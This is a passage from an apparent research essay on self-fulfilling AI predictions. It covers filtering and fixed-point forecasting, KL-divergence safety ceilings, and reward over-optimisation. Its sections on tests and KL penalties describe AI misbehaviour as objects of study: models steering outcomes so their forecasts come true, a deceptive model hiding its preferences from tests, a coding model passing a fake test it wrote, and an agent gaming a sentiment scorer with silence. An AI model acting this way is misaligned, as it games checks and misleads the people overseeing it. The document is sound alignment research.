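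Even after training, the models were wrong about half the time when predicting something as simple as the second character of a short answer they would give. If each prediction in a three-level stack were right half the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only one time in eight. The models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training didn't consistently help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

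These models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model that can reason in writing also has a much easier method, which is to draft a forecast, work out how readers would respond, and revise the draft before showing it to anyone. Given the newspaper's reaction function, it can solve f(p) = p with algebra.

Hubinger and colleagues note that the training data probably contain examples of people reasoning this way about the effects of their own predictions. A model could therefore learn the method from finished text, even though training on that text never rewarded the model for using it. They worry less about a model that follows the recursion only to a limited depth than about one that solves for a fixed point, but they point out that nobody knows which prediction the limited recursion would start from.

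### The acted-on versus ignored test

In Binder's experiment, the model's guess about its second character doesn't affect what that character is. The experiment therefore lacks the most important feature of a self-fulfilling prediction, and the model can't improve its accuracy by choosing a guess for its effect. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a test in which the prediction does affect the outcome, and included it in a list of possible signs that a model is behaving like an agent.

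In one test, researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it tells them. They then ask it to predict something complicated about their own future, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model prefers predictions that are easy to get right, it should name a simple experiment with an obvious result, because naming the experiment helps make it happen. The researchers then repeat the question but say they will ignore the answer. Naming an experiment no longer makes it more likely, so the model should stop favoring simple ones.

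No one appears to have published results from this test. They would help show how a model trained only on past text behaves once it has evidence of its own influence. Hudson lists this situation among the possible sources of performative prediction.

Hubinger and colleagues require that the model not have trained on questions like these, since developers could train it to give whichever answer they wanted. For such tests in general, they recommend comparing models with people, because a model that imitates a person may show that person's preferences. They also warn that a deceptive model could hide its preferences, so a reassuring result wouldn't prove that it had none.

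A shift towards simple experiments would also be hard to interpret. Once people promise to do whatever the model names, its prediction becomes advice, and a helpful assistant may recommend a simple experiment because it is cheap and likely to work. In the other half of the test, where people ignore the prediction, the model might change its forecast because it infers that something strange has happened. Hubinger and colleagues observe elsewhere that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor.

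A better experiment would make the options equally useful and vary only how predictable they are. For example, researchers could give the model a choice of two coins, one fair and one heavily biased, and ask it to predict which coin they will watch and how it will land. They would promise to watch whichever coin it names. If the model named the biased coin more often under this promise than when the researchers promised to ignore its answer, a preference for predictability would be a more natural explanation.

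Højmark and colleagues gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader. Researchers could use the same method to give copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether anyone acts on its forecasts. That would be more convincing than stating it in a prompt, which the model may not believe.

### Telling filtering from fixed-point solving

A preference for easy predictions would suggest that a model is steering, but its absence wouldn't show how the model handles self-reference. The newspaper example shows what evidence would help. Suppose the model's ordinary forecasts are the mixture from the earlier filtering example, in which only 23% are accurate. Researchers then tell it that depositors will read the forecast and describe how they tend to react. Different mechanisms would lead to different outputs:

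| What the model does | Forecasts it prints |
|---|---|
| Imitates a typical forecaster without checking | The same mixture as before, mostly inaccurate |
| Filters, but treats its own forecast as evidence | Possibly the same mixture as before |
| Filters using the true reaction function | 10%, 60% and 90%, at odds of 20 to 2 to 1 |
| Corrects a first guess many times | 10% or 90%, and almost never 60% |
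| Solves for a fixed point | Any of the three, at odds that may have nothing to do with the ordinary ones |
| Maximises its log score after readers react | 97.3% |

The researchers would have to repeat the question many times, since a single accurate forecast of 10% could come from several of these mechanisms. They would also need to measure the model's ordinary odds separately, using a prompt in which nobody will read the forecast. None of the experiments on simulated users or self-prediction measured outputs this way. In all of them, the model's prediction had no effect on what it was predicting.

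Even this design couldn't separate every mechanism. A model that solves for all three fixed points and then picks among them at its ordinary odds would produce the same forecasts as a filter, equally often, so the difference wouldn't matter to depositors on this question. It could matter on a question where the model would ordinarily almost never write an accurate answer. A filter that tried a limited number of drafts would find nothing to keep, while a solver would still produce an answer.

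If a model worked out its forecast in writing, that reasoning might reveal which method it used. Otherwise, researchers would have to look inside the network for candidate forecasts and for the calculation that accepts or rejects them. Such a search is worthwhile because *Looking Inward* suggests that a model can represent an answer internally without writing it. But Binder and colleagues inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not identify the mechanism.

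## Whether outputs can be filtered for coming true

A developer could select self-fulfilling outputs without knowing how the model handles self-reference. They could ask for such outputs in the prompt. They could simulate how readers would react to each draft and keep the drafts whose predictions match the reaction. Or they could publish predictions and keep the ones that came true. Jose's safety argument depends on a method that removes outputs that aren't self-fulfilling without changing the relative probabilities of those that are.

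Let E be the event that an output would be accurate after people had read it, and let P(E) be the share of the model's ordinary outputs for which E holds. In the newspaper example, P(E) was 23%.

### Asking for a self-fulfilling prediction

A prompt conditions a model only on text. Hubinger and colleagues call this an *observation conditional* and give the example of a camera in a vault. Someone can condition a model on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there, since a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a prompt saying that a forecast made itself come true conditions the model only on that claim, which may be false.

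Suppose 1% of the forecasts in the training text were self-fulfilling, and a note describing the forecast as self-fulfilling accompanies 20% of these and 2% of the others. About 9% of the forecasts with the note are then self-fulfilling. Including the note in the prompt therefore raises the share ninefold, but most outputs are still not self-fulfilling.

Developers could improve on this by checking a large set of forecasts themselves and training the model further on accurate labels. Hubinger and colleagues count such fine-tuning as another way to condition a model. But even an accurate label can mislead, because a model infers past conditions from later events. In their example, learning that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Likewise, a label marking a forecast of a bank run as having come true suggests that the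 bank was already in trouble. The model then writes its forecast as if the bank were weak, even though the newspaper prints it about a sound bank.

### Simulating the reaction to each draft

A simulator avoids this problem if it predicts how the actual readers would respond to a particular draft. The model writes a draft, the simulator predicts what would happen after people read it, and the developer keeps the draft if its prediction matches the simulator's. On average, this takes 1/P(E) drafts for each one kept, where P(E) is the probability that a draft qualifies. The average is between four and five drafts if 23% qualify, 100 if 1% do, and a million if one in a million does. When matches are rare, a 95% chance of getting at least one takes about three times the average number of drafts.

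A yes-or-no forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible answers, so the developer can test every one instead of sampling. They can find that 10%, 60% and 90% pass, then choose among them at the model's ordinary odds of 20 to 2 to 1. This gives exactly the same result as filtering. If the simulator produces outcomes one at a time, estimating a chance near 50% to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 of them. Testing all 101 answers therefore takes about a million simulated outcomes, which is a lot of computation for one forecast but possible.

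An exact prediction of someone's reply will almost never come true. UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the human side of conversations, had a perplexity of about 15 on people's messages. At that perplexity, the chance of matching a typical 20-token reply word for word is about one in 300 billion trillion. The developer would have to count a prediction as correct if the reply has the same meaning, or check only whether the model predicted that the person would agree. A looser test also accepts vague predictions, such as "you will have some doubts about this", which fits almost any reply.

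Approximate matches make sense for probabilities too because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, readers can rely on a forecast if the gap between p and f(p) is small. In the bank example, allowing a gap of one percentage point increases the number of acceptable forecasts from three to 18: 9% to 11%, 56% to 64%, and 87% to 92%. Half of them are around 60% because the slope of f is closest to one there, so changing the forecast changes the true chance by nearly the same amount. A tolerance therefore favours forecasts in the range where the true chance follows the forecast most closely.

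Sometimes no forecast will pass the filter, even with a generous tolerance. For the road that all drivers avoid once the announced chance of a jam reaches 50%, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A filter therefore needs a limit on the number of drafts, after which it reports that it has found no answer.

An imperfect simulator may hide such a failure. Suppose that 1% of drafts are self-fulfilling, and the simulator passes 90% of these but also 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 drafts, it passes 90 of the 100 that qualify and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 drafts that pass, about 15%, are really self-fulfilling. The proportion depends heavily on how common such drafts were to begin with:

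| Self-fulfilling share of all drafts | Real share of those kept, if 5% of the others pass | Real share of those kept, if 0.5% of the others pass |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

With the less accurate simulator, a draft passes after about 17 attempts if 1% of drafts qualify and after 20 if none do, so the developer would hardly notice the difference. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of passing drafts that actually qualify from 15% to 77%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Running the same simulator again would mostly repeat the same errors. A simulator with the auto-suggestive delusion treats a made-up warning as evidence that the bank is in trouble, so it could pass every forecast both times.

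To learn real reactions to forecasts, a simulator needs records of what forecasters published as well as what happened. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when such records are enough to determine the expected outcome for a case with known features if someone sets the prediction to a chosen value. In general, the records aren't enough. For example, if a newspaper always computes its forecast from a bank's accounts, banks with the same accounts get the same forecast, so nobody can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the accounts.

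Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can separate the two:

- The forecaster adds some randomness, so similar banks receive different forecasts.
- The forecasts are discrete. If the newspaper rounds to the nearest 10%, banks with estimated risks of 34.9% and 35.1% are almost identical but receive forecasts of 30% and 40%.
- The forecasting model is more complex than the direct relationship between accounts and outcomes. Irregularities in its forecasts that reappear in the outcomes then reveal its influence.

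They also show that if a developer ignores the published forecasts, switching to a new forecasting model can add error. When outcomes respond linearly to predictions, this extra error grows with the square of the predictions' influence and with the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. A simulator trained on reactions to cautious forecasts could therefore be badly wrong about bold ones, which a filter might still let through.

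### Filtering inside the model

A model could in principle produce only self-fulfilling outputs without writing and discarding drafts. It would have to choose each token with this probability:

p(next token | prefix, E) ∝ p(next token | prefix) · P(E | prefix, next token)

The prefix is the text so far, and ∝ means the model rescales the results to add up to one. The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the chance that the finished output will be self-fulfilling if that token comes next.

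Suppose a forecast begins "The bank will", and the model is choosing between two words:

| Next word | Ordinary probability | Chance that the finished forecast is self-fulfilling | Product | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survive | 70% | 20% | 0.14 | 44% |
| fail | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 56% |

The products add up to 0.32, which was the chance of E before the model chose a word. Each step multiplies the next word's ordinary probability by the new chance of E and divides it by the previous one, so the intermediate values cancel. A finished text therefore has its ordinary probability multiplied by P(E | text)/P(E). A developer would get the same distribution by discarding the texts for which E did not happen.

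The second factor is the harder one to estimate. Software could do it by completing the text many times from each possible next token and simulating the reaction to every completion. With 50 plausible tokens at each step, 100 completions for each token and a text of 200 tokens, this takes a million completions. A developer could instead train a separate model on published outputs and their results to predict success from a partial text. Training it would require the kind of records Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe.

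The language model might also estimate the factor itself. It may have learned from its training text how people react to forecasts, but pretraining doesn't teach it to multiply its probabilities by the factor. Further training could. If developers repeatedly generated outputs, removed those that failed the test and trained the model on the rest, it would learn to write self-fulfilling text directly, but it would also learn any errors in the test.

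Small errors in the factor can compound. If the estimates favour a style by 5% too much at every token, a 200-token text in that style becomes about 17,000 times too likely relative to one in a neutral style. For rare events, the model must also distinguish between tiny probabilities, such as one in a million and two in a million, near the start of a text, when most of what will decide the reader's response is still unwritten.

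### Searching when matches are rare

If few drafts pass, a developer may want to search for fixed points directly. This is easy for one yes-or-no forecast with a continuous reaction function. In the bank example, a forecast of 0% is too low and one of 50% is too high, so a fixed point lies between them. Each test of the midpoint halves the range, so seven tests locate the fixed point to within a percentage point. This search finds 10%, no matter how rarely the model would have written that number.

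The problem is much harder with many linked forecasts. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to find a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. The paper measures the strength of the model's influence with a number ρ, which in the simplest case is the largest distance the outcomes can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. If ρ is below one, repeated retraining settles on a stable model. When ρ is just above one, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game that no player can improve on alone. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

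The difficulty remains when the loss is a squared error and outcomes respond linearly, provided that each parameter has to stay within fixed limits. It begins at some strength ρ above one, and the threshold depends on the precision the developer wants. With an allowed error of about 0.0015, on the scale that Anagnostides and colleagues use, the problem can be hard at ρ = 1.1. They also prove that some cases require exponentially many rounds of retraining, whatever method the developer uses to choose the next model. These are worst cases, and real audiences may be easier. An efficient method also exists when ρ is only very slightly above one.

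Checking a proposed solution is easier than finding one by sampling, because each sample has to get every part of the solution right at once. If a newspaper forecasts runs on 20 banks whose depositors watch one another, and each forecast independently has a 23% chance of fitting the others, all 20 will fit in about one draft in six trillion.

### Publishing first and selecting afterwards

Instead of using a simulator, a developer can publish predictions to real readers, wait, and keep the ones that come true. This avoids simulation error, but people act on the predictions before the developer selects any, and discarding a prediction later doesn't undo the harm it caused. If 1% of predictions qualify, the developer publishes about 99 others for each one they keep. One of those might be a reassuring forecast that persuades depositors to stay with a bank that then fails, so that they lose their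 money.

A prediction can be checked only after the event, so one that came true is useful only as a training example or as a reason to trust the model that wrote it. Neither use is safe if the predictions came true by harming people, as when medical models pass accuracy checks because doctors acted on their predictions and withheld treatment. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions which steer outcomes create new responsibilities for developers and regulators, and that researchers on fairness in AI have paid little attention to them.

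Selecting predictions by their results also selects lucky guesses. In an old share-tip fraud, the sender tells half of 1,024 people that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, though the sender knows nothing about shares.

Even without fraud, readers may have no effect on most of the predictions that come true. Suppose a newsletter publishes 1,000 share forecasts, and half would come true if nobody read them. Its readers trade enough to affect 100 of the shares, which raises the success rate of those forecasts to 80%. The newsletter keeps the 530 forecasts that come true, but publication accounts for only 30 of them.

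Withholding a random half of the forecasts would reveal the average effect of publishing them, since 53% of the published forecasts and 50% of the withheld ones would come true. It wouldn't show which forecasts came true because people read them. A single outcome also can't show whether a forecast's stated probability was accurate. If a bank fails after a 60% forecast of failure, the true chance could have been 20% or 95%.

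A forecast that fitted last month's readers and economy may not fit this month's. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that respond partly to the deployed model and partly to outside forces. If outside forces account for a share α of the data, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from a stable model by at most 1 − α times the usual factor. For example, if the usual factor is 2 and outside forces account for 60% of the data, each round shrinks the distance to at most 80% of what it was. Outside forces can therefore make retraining settle when it otherwise wouldn't. But they also move the stable point, and the farther it moves in total, the weaker the guarantee on the extra loss that retraining accumulates.

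### How strongly people react to published predictions

How much a filter changes depends on how strongly readers actually react to the forecasts. If they ignore them, any ordinary accurate forecast passes. If they do exactly what is predicted, every forecast passes, and if they always do the opposite, no definite prediction does. The filter is most selective between these extremes.

Elections provide much of the evidence. Some French overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had made the result public. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used a change in the law to estimate that knowing these polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Knowing them also affected bandwagon voting, in which people switch to the expected winner. In the second round of the 2017 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published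 exit polls while people in France were still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports that turnout then fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points.

Polls before election day leave more doubt about the result, and the evidence on their effects is mixed. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Do Polls Affect Elections?*, matched the release dates of polls on Swiss referendums to daily counts of postal votes in Geneva. Turnout rose sharply just after a poll showed a close race. *Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats* (2024) finds that British polls predicting a one-sided election reduce turnout, especially in constituencies that people already consider safe.

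However, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues found no such effect in two American field experiments, reported in *One in a Million* (2017). In 2010, they showed voters either the closest or the least close recent poll for their state's governor's race. The polls changed what people expected but not whether they voted. In 2014, they sent similar polls on postcards to about 80,000 households and could rule out that the closer poll raised turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points. Some people may not have read the postcards, but that wouldn't explain the 2010 result. Real polls also reach campaigns and newspapers, which may then work harder to get people to vote, so a poll may affect turnout more through them than through each voter's own calculation.

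People also respond differently to the same information depending on how a forecast presents it. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) told some people that a candidate would get 55% of the vote and others that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, two descriptions of the same race in their example. On average, the first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and the second expected 64.6%. A simulator would therefore have to model how people interpret a forecast's exact wording.

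Westwood and colleagues also ran a voting game in which 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team, and gained or lost $2 depending on the result. Raising the announced odds from 50% to 70% reduced voting by 3.4 points, and raising them to 90% reduced it by 6.9. Changing the predicted vote share had no detectable effect.

Lower turnout can make a forecast true or false only if it affects one side more than the other, and the game showed no sign that the effect differed between likely winners and likely losers. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 may have been partly self-defeating, because the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish that the forecasts changed the result.

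Bandwagon effects favour the predicted winner more directly. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 among political groups. Showing them polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7% on average. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes an experiment in which researchers told people how much support three public policies had. Their own attitudes shifted by different amounts depending on the issue.

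Financial markets can react to a forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, a flaw in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly raised the Republicans' chance of keeping the House to 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that their odds on the betting market PredictIt moved above 50%, and that US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The mistaken forecast had moved the markets, but the Republicans still lost the House. A developer who tested predictions against market odds instead of election results would have counted this one as partly self-fulfilling.

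*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that market odds influence donors, journalists and politicians much more than they influence ordinary voters, and that lasting price changes matter more than brief ones. The price of a Polymarket contract on a Trump victory rose by 11 cents on the dollar after the presidential debate of June 2024, but only 2 cents of the rise remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price also rose by 11 cents and stayed there. Nechepurenko predicts that the second rise had more influence, but his index is based on trading data and doesn't measure what donors or politicians did.

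In the clearest recent case of self-fulfilment, one person had complete control over the outcome. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* describes a Coinbase earnings call in October 2025. People had bet on which words Brian Armstrong, the head of the company, would say during the call. At the end, Armstrong mentioned the bets and read out a list of the words so that some of the bettors would win. A filter that kept only predictions that came true would have passed almost any list he was willing to read.

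Evidence on predictions by AI comes mainly from artificial tasks. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* reports three experiments that Naito and Shirado ran before the repeated game described earlier, in which participants chose only once. They again used Newcomb's problem, with a guaranteed dollar in one box and a possible $3 prize in the other. Nobody saw the prediction before choosing. In the largest experiment, 42% to 45% gave up the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had decided whether the prize was there.

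In written scenarios, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 11% of the time with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's. People may therefore adapt to a predictor even when they haven't seen its forecast. A simulator that models only the text of a forecast would not capture this effect.

In the repeated game, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Participants' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58%. The supposed AI did no forecasting in any of these experiments, and Naito and Shirado suggest that a system with a real record of success could have a stronger effect.

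## How much protection closeness to the base distribution gives

Filtering can make harmful outputs more common by a factor of at most 1/P(E), where P(E) is the share of unfiltered outputs that would prove accurate once people had read them. Jose gave no figures for how safe filtered outputs would be, but a developer can use this factor to calculate an upper limit on how common harmful ones would be.

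### A ceiling for filtered outputs

Call an output harmful if publishing it would do serious damage, and let P(harm) be the share of ordinary outputs that are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the harmful share after filtering:

P(harm | E) = P(E | harm) · P(harm) / P(E) ≤ P(harm) / P(E)

The inequality holds because P(E | harm), the share of harmful outputs that pass, can't exceed one. The developer doesn't need to know how harmful outputs make themselves true, because the bound covers the case where all of them pass.

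The KL divergence measures how far filtering has moved the distribution. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. After a strict filter, every surviving output is 1/P(E) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is −ln P(E). If 0.1% of ordinary outputs are harmful, the ceilings are:

| Share of ordinary outputs that pass | KL divergence | Highest possible share of harmful outputs |
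|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 nats | 0.5% |
| 2% | 3.9 nats | 5% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 100% |

In the last row the ceiling is useless, since every output that passes could be harmful. Jose's claim in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* has the condition that a self-fulfilling trajectory "isn't too unlikely". Under the formula, this means self-fulfilling outputs have to be much more common than harmful ones.

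A developer also has to know how rare harmful outputs are. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 ordinary outputs and find no harmful ones. If only 0.1% of outputs pass the filter and the developer wants at most 1% of those to be harmful, the rate among ordinary outputs must be below one in 100,000. Confirming that takes about 300,000 ordinary outputs with no harmful ones.

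The actual increase depends on how often harmful outputs pass the filter compared with other outputs. Suppose harmful outputs fulfil themselves 80% of the time, perhaps because frightening messages have a strong effect on readers, and other outputs do 10% of the time. About 10% of all outputs then pass, and filtering raises the harmful share from 0.1% to 0.79%, roughly eightfold. If harmful outputs passed less often than the others, filtering would make the model safer.

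A small KL divergence doesn't rule out an eightfold increase in the probability of harmful texts. In this example, suppose each harmful text has an 80% chance of passing and each other text has a 10% chance. The distribution of texts then moves by only about 0.01 nats, because almost every text keeps nearly its old probability and the harmful ones are too rare to affect the average much.

### The same distance under other methods

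KL divergence is an average, so a method can keep it small while making a few rare outputs hundreds of times as likely. If 0.1% of the base distribution's outputs are harmful, a filter that passes 20% of outputs can raise that share to at most 0.5%, with a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. An arbitrary shift with the same divergence can raise it to about 32%. That shift makes harmful outputs 324 times as likely, which adds 0.324 × ln 324 = 1.87 nats, and makes all other outputs about a third less likely, which subtracts 0.26.

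Common selection methods fall between these extremes:

| Method | KL divergence | Highest possible share of harmful outputs, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes 20% of outputs | 1.61 nats | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer that draws from the top 20% | 1.61 nats | 0.5% |
| Best of 12 | at most 1.57 nats | 1.2% |
| Any shift with a KL divergence of ln 5 | 1.61 nats | 32% |

A *quantilizer* ranks actions by a score and picks one at random from the best 20%, say, of what the base distribution would produce. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as an alternative to systems that always take the top-scoring action. A quantilizer is a filter that passes only the best 20%, so the same ceiling applies. The ceiling also limits expected harm, which depends on severity as well as probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work,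 reports that drawing from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected any of the apples. But someone still has to estimate how bad the heap is and decide how much risk to accept, and the comparison doesn't explain how to do either.

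In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of the selected drafts from the model's original distribution is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. The divergence can be much lower than this. For a model that gives two answers equally often, it never exceeds ln 2, however many drafts the developer takes. The paper's formula for the probability of each selected draft also implies that no output becomes more than n times as likely. That limit gives little protection when n is 1,000. If one in 1,000 of the model's drafts is harmful, a scorer that ranks harmful drafts first would return one 63% of the time.

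Best-of-n also always returns a draft. If none of the 12 drafts would come true, a filter reports failure, while best-of-12 returns the one that would come closest to doing so.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model itself. Developers train the model to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, so a larger β keeps it closer to the base. The optimal model gives each text its base probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this is the same as updating the base distribution on evidence. The method can therefore reproduce a filter exactly if the developer sets β to 1 and uses ln P(E | text), the logarithm of a text's chance of coming true, as the reward.

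The match depends on β. Halving β squares each text's chance of passing, as if the prediction had to come true on two independent occasions. With the 80% and 10% rates, this raises the harmful share from 0.79% to 6.0%. At β = 1/3, the share reaches 34%.

Training can even produce the worst shift in the table. If the reward were one point for harmful outputs and nothing for the rest, a β of about 0.16 would give a KL divergence of ln 5 and make 32% of outputs harmful. Although nobody would choose that reward deliberately, the penalty is meant to limit the damage when a reward is wrong. A filter with the same faulty test would be worse, because it would pass only harmful outputs. But it would reject 999 of every 1,000 drafts, and a developer who knew the ceiling would see from this that the ceiling no longer gave any protection.

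### Rewards with extreme errors

If the reward has no upper limit, a KL penalty may fail much more badly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. They prove that if the measured reward is *heavy-tailed* under the base model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to that model in KL divergence. When the errors cause the heavy tail, those policies may be no more useful than the base model.

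Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The proof raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. Here is the price of adding 10 points to the average in this way, for a heavy tail in which the ordinary chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ and a light one in which it is e^(−t):

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
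|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with less and less divergence from the base distribution by exploiting larger errors more rarely. The divergence required stays near 10 nats if the tail is light.

Filtering for a high measured score has a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to its ordinary level, because the outputs that pass are the ones with the largest errors. The filter is then useless rather than dangerous, since the outputs are on average no worse than before. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value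 has no upper limit, average true value instead rises without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score text according to learned human preferences, to see which case applies in practice. Both models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored unusually highly. If a chat model wrote the best of these 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only 0.026, so this would be a very inefficient way to exploit errors. But they didn't search all possible sequences, and they note that errors in real reward models probably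 aren't independent of true value, in which case over-optimisation can happen even with light tails.

The unlimited version of this problem doesn't arise when the reward has a maximum, as it does with a pass-or-fail test for self-fulfilment or a log score, which can't exceed zero. Trading profits have no maximum, so a forecaster that developers reward for them isn't protected in this way. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as an example of a reward that really is heavy-tailed, and capping it would teach the system to ignore large gains and losses.

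*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) addresses this result by replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in probability more heavily. It proves that a fixed bound on the Rényi divergence prevents unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of heavy tails. The simplest member of the family, of order 2, is the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the running example, a bound of ln 5 on the order-2 divergence allows at most 6.4% harm, compared with 32% for the same bound on KL. At the extreme end of the family, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio, and the maximum harm is 0.5%, the same as for the filter.

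### Staying close to an imperfect imitation

All these ceilings are based on distance from the base model. Developers trust the base model mainly because it imitates people, but it gives some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a small KL divergence from the model doesn't guarantee a small one from the people it imitates. Suppose bank analysts never invent a warning, but a model that imitates them does so 0.5% of the time. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the analysts.

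By their main theorem, the gap matters most in new situations. People might start behaving differently after an unprecedented event, and an ideal imitator must give noticeable probability to new behaviour that is simple to describe. An optimiser can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then switch to a strategy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The KL divergence this requires is at most roughly the length of a short program that describes the event and the reward. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The theorem assumes an idealised imitator that no computer could run.

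Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. They rewarded the agent for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total KL divergence from the base model, also Mixtral, to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. This led the student to reply with silence too, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, so the agent received half the maximum reward each time. The first few empty turns used most of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used very little of the rest. The agent with 10 nats followed the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent 85%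 of the time, and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats allows a large change in behaviour, even though it averages only about 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a filter with that budget could pass as few as one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than its distance from Mixtral suggested. They recommend setting limits on the whole conversation rather than on each token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent even more of the time.

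The filter's ceiling is also too loose to be useful after a shift of 10 nats. It guarantees that at most 1% of outputs are harmful only if fewer than one in 2.2 million were harmful before the shift.

Cohen and colleagues suggest staying close to a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people it imitates. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. With high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

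### KL penalties in recent experiments

Later experiments suggest that a KL penalty often limits *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. However, the penalty often does this by preventing the model from learning much. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model trained without a penalty learned to define its own fake test and pass it, which it did in 49.8% of its answers under one prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but the model's accuracy then stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

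*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares KL-penalised training with filtering and finds that the penalty pulls a model towards the "filter baseline", the mixture of honest and cheating answers among the base model's accepted outputs. This helps if training would otherwise lead to more cheating than the baseline. In one setting, training without the penalty reduced cheating below the baseline, and a strong penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The result supports part of Jose's reasoning, because a strong enough penalty can preserve the base model's odds during training. But it also means that a developer gets whatever odds the base model had.

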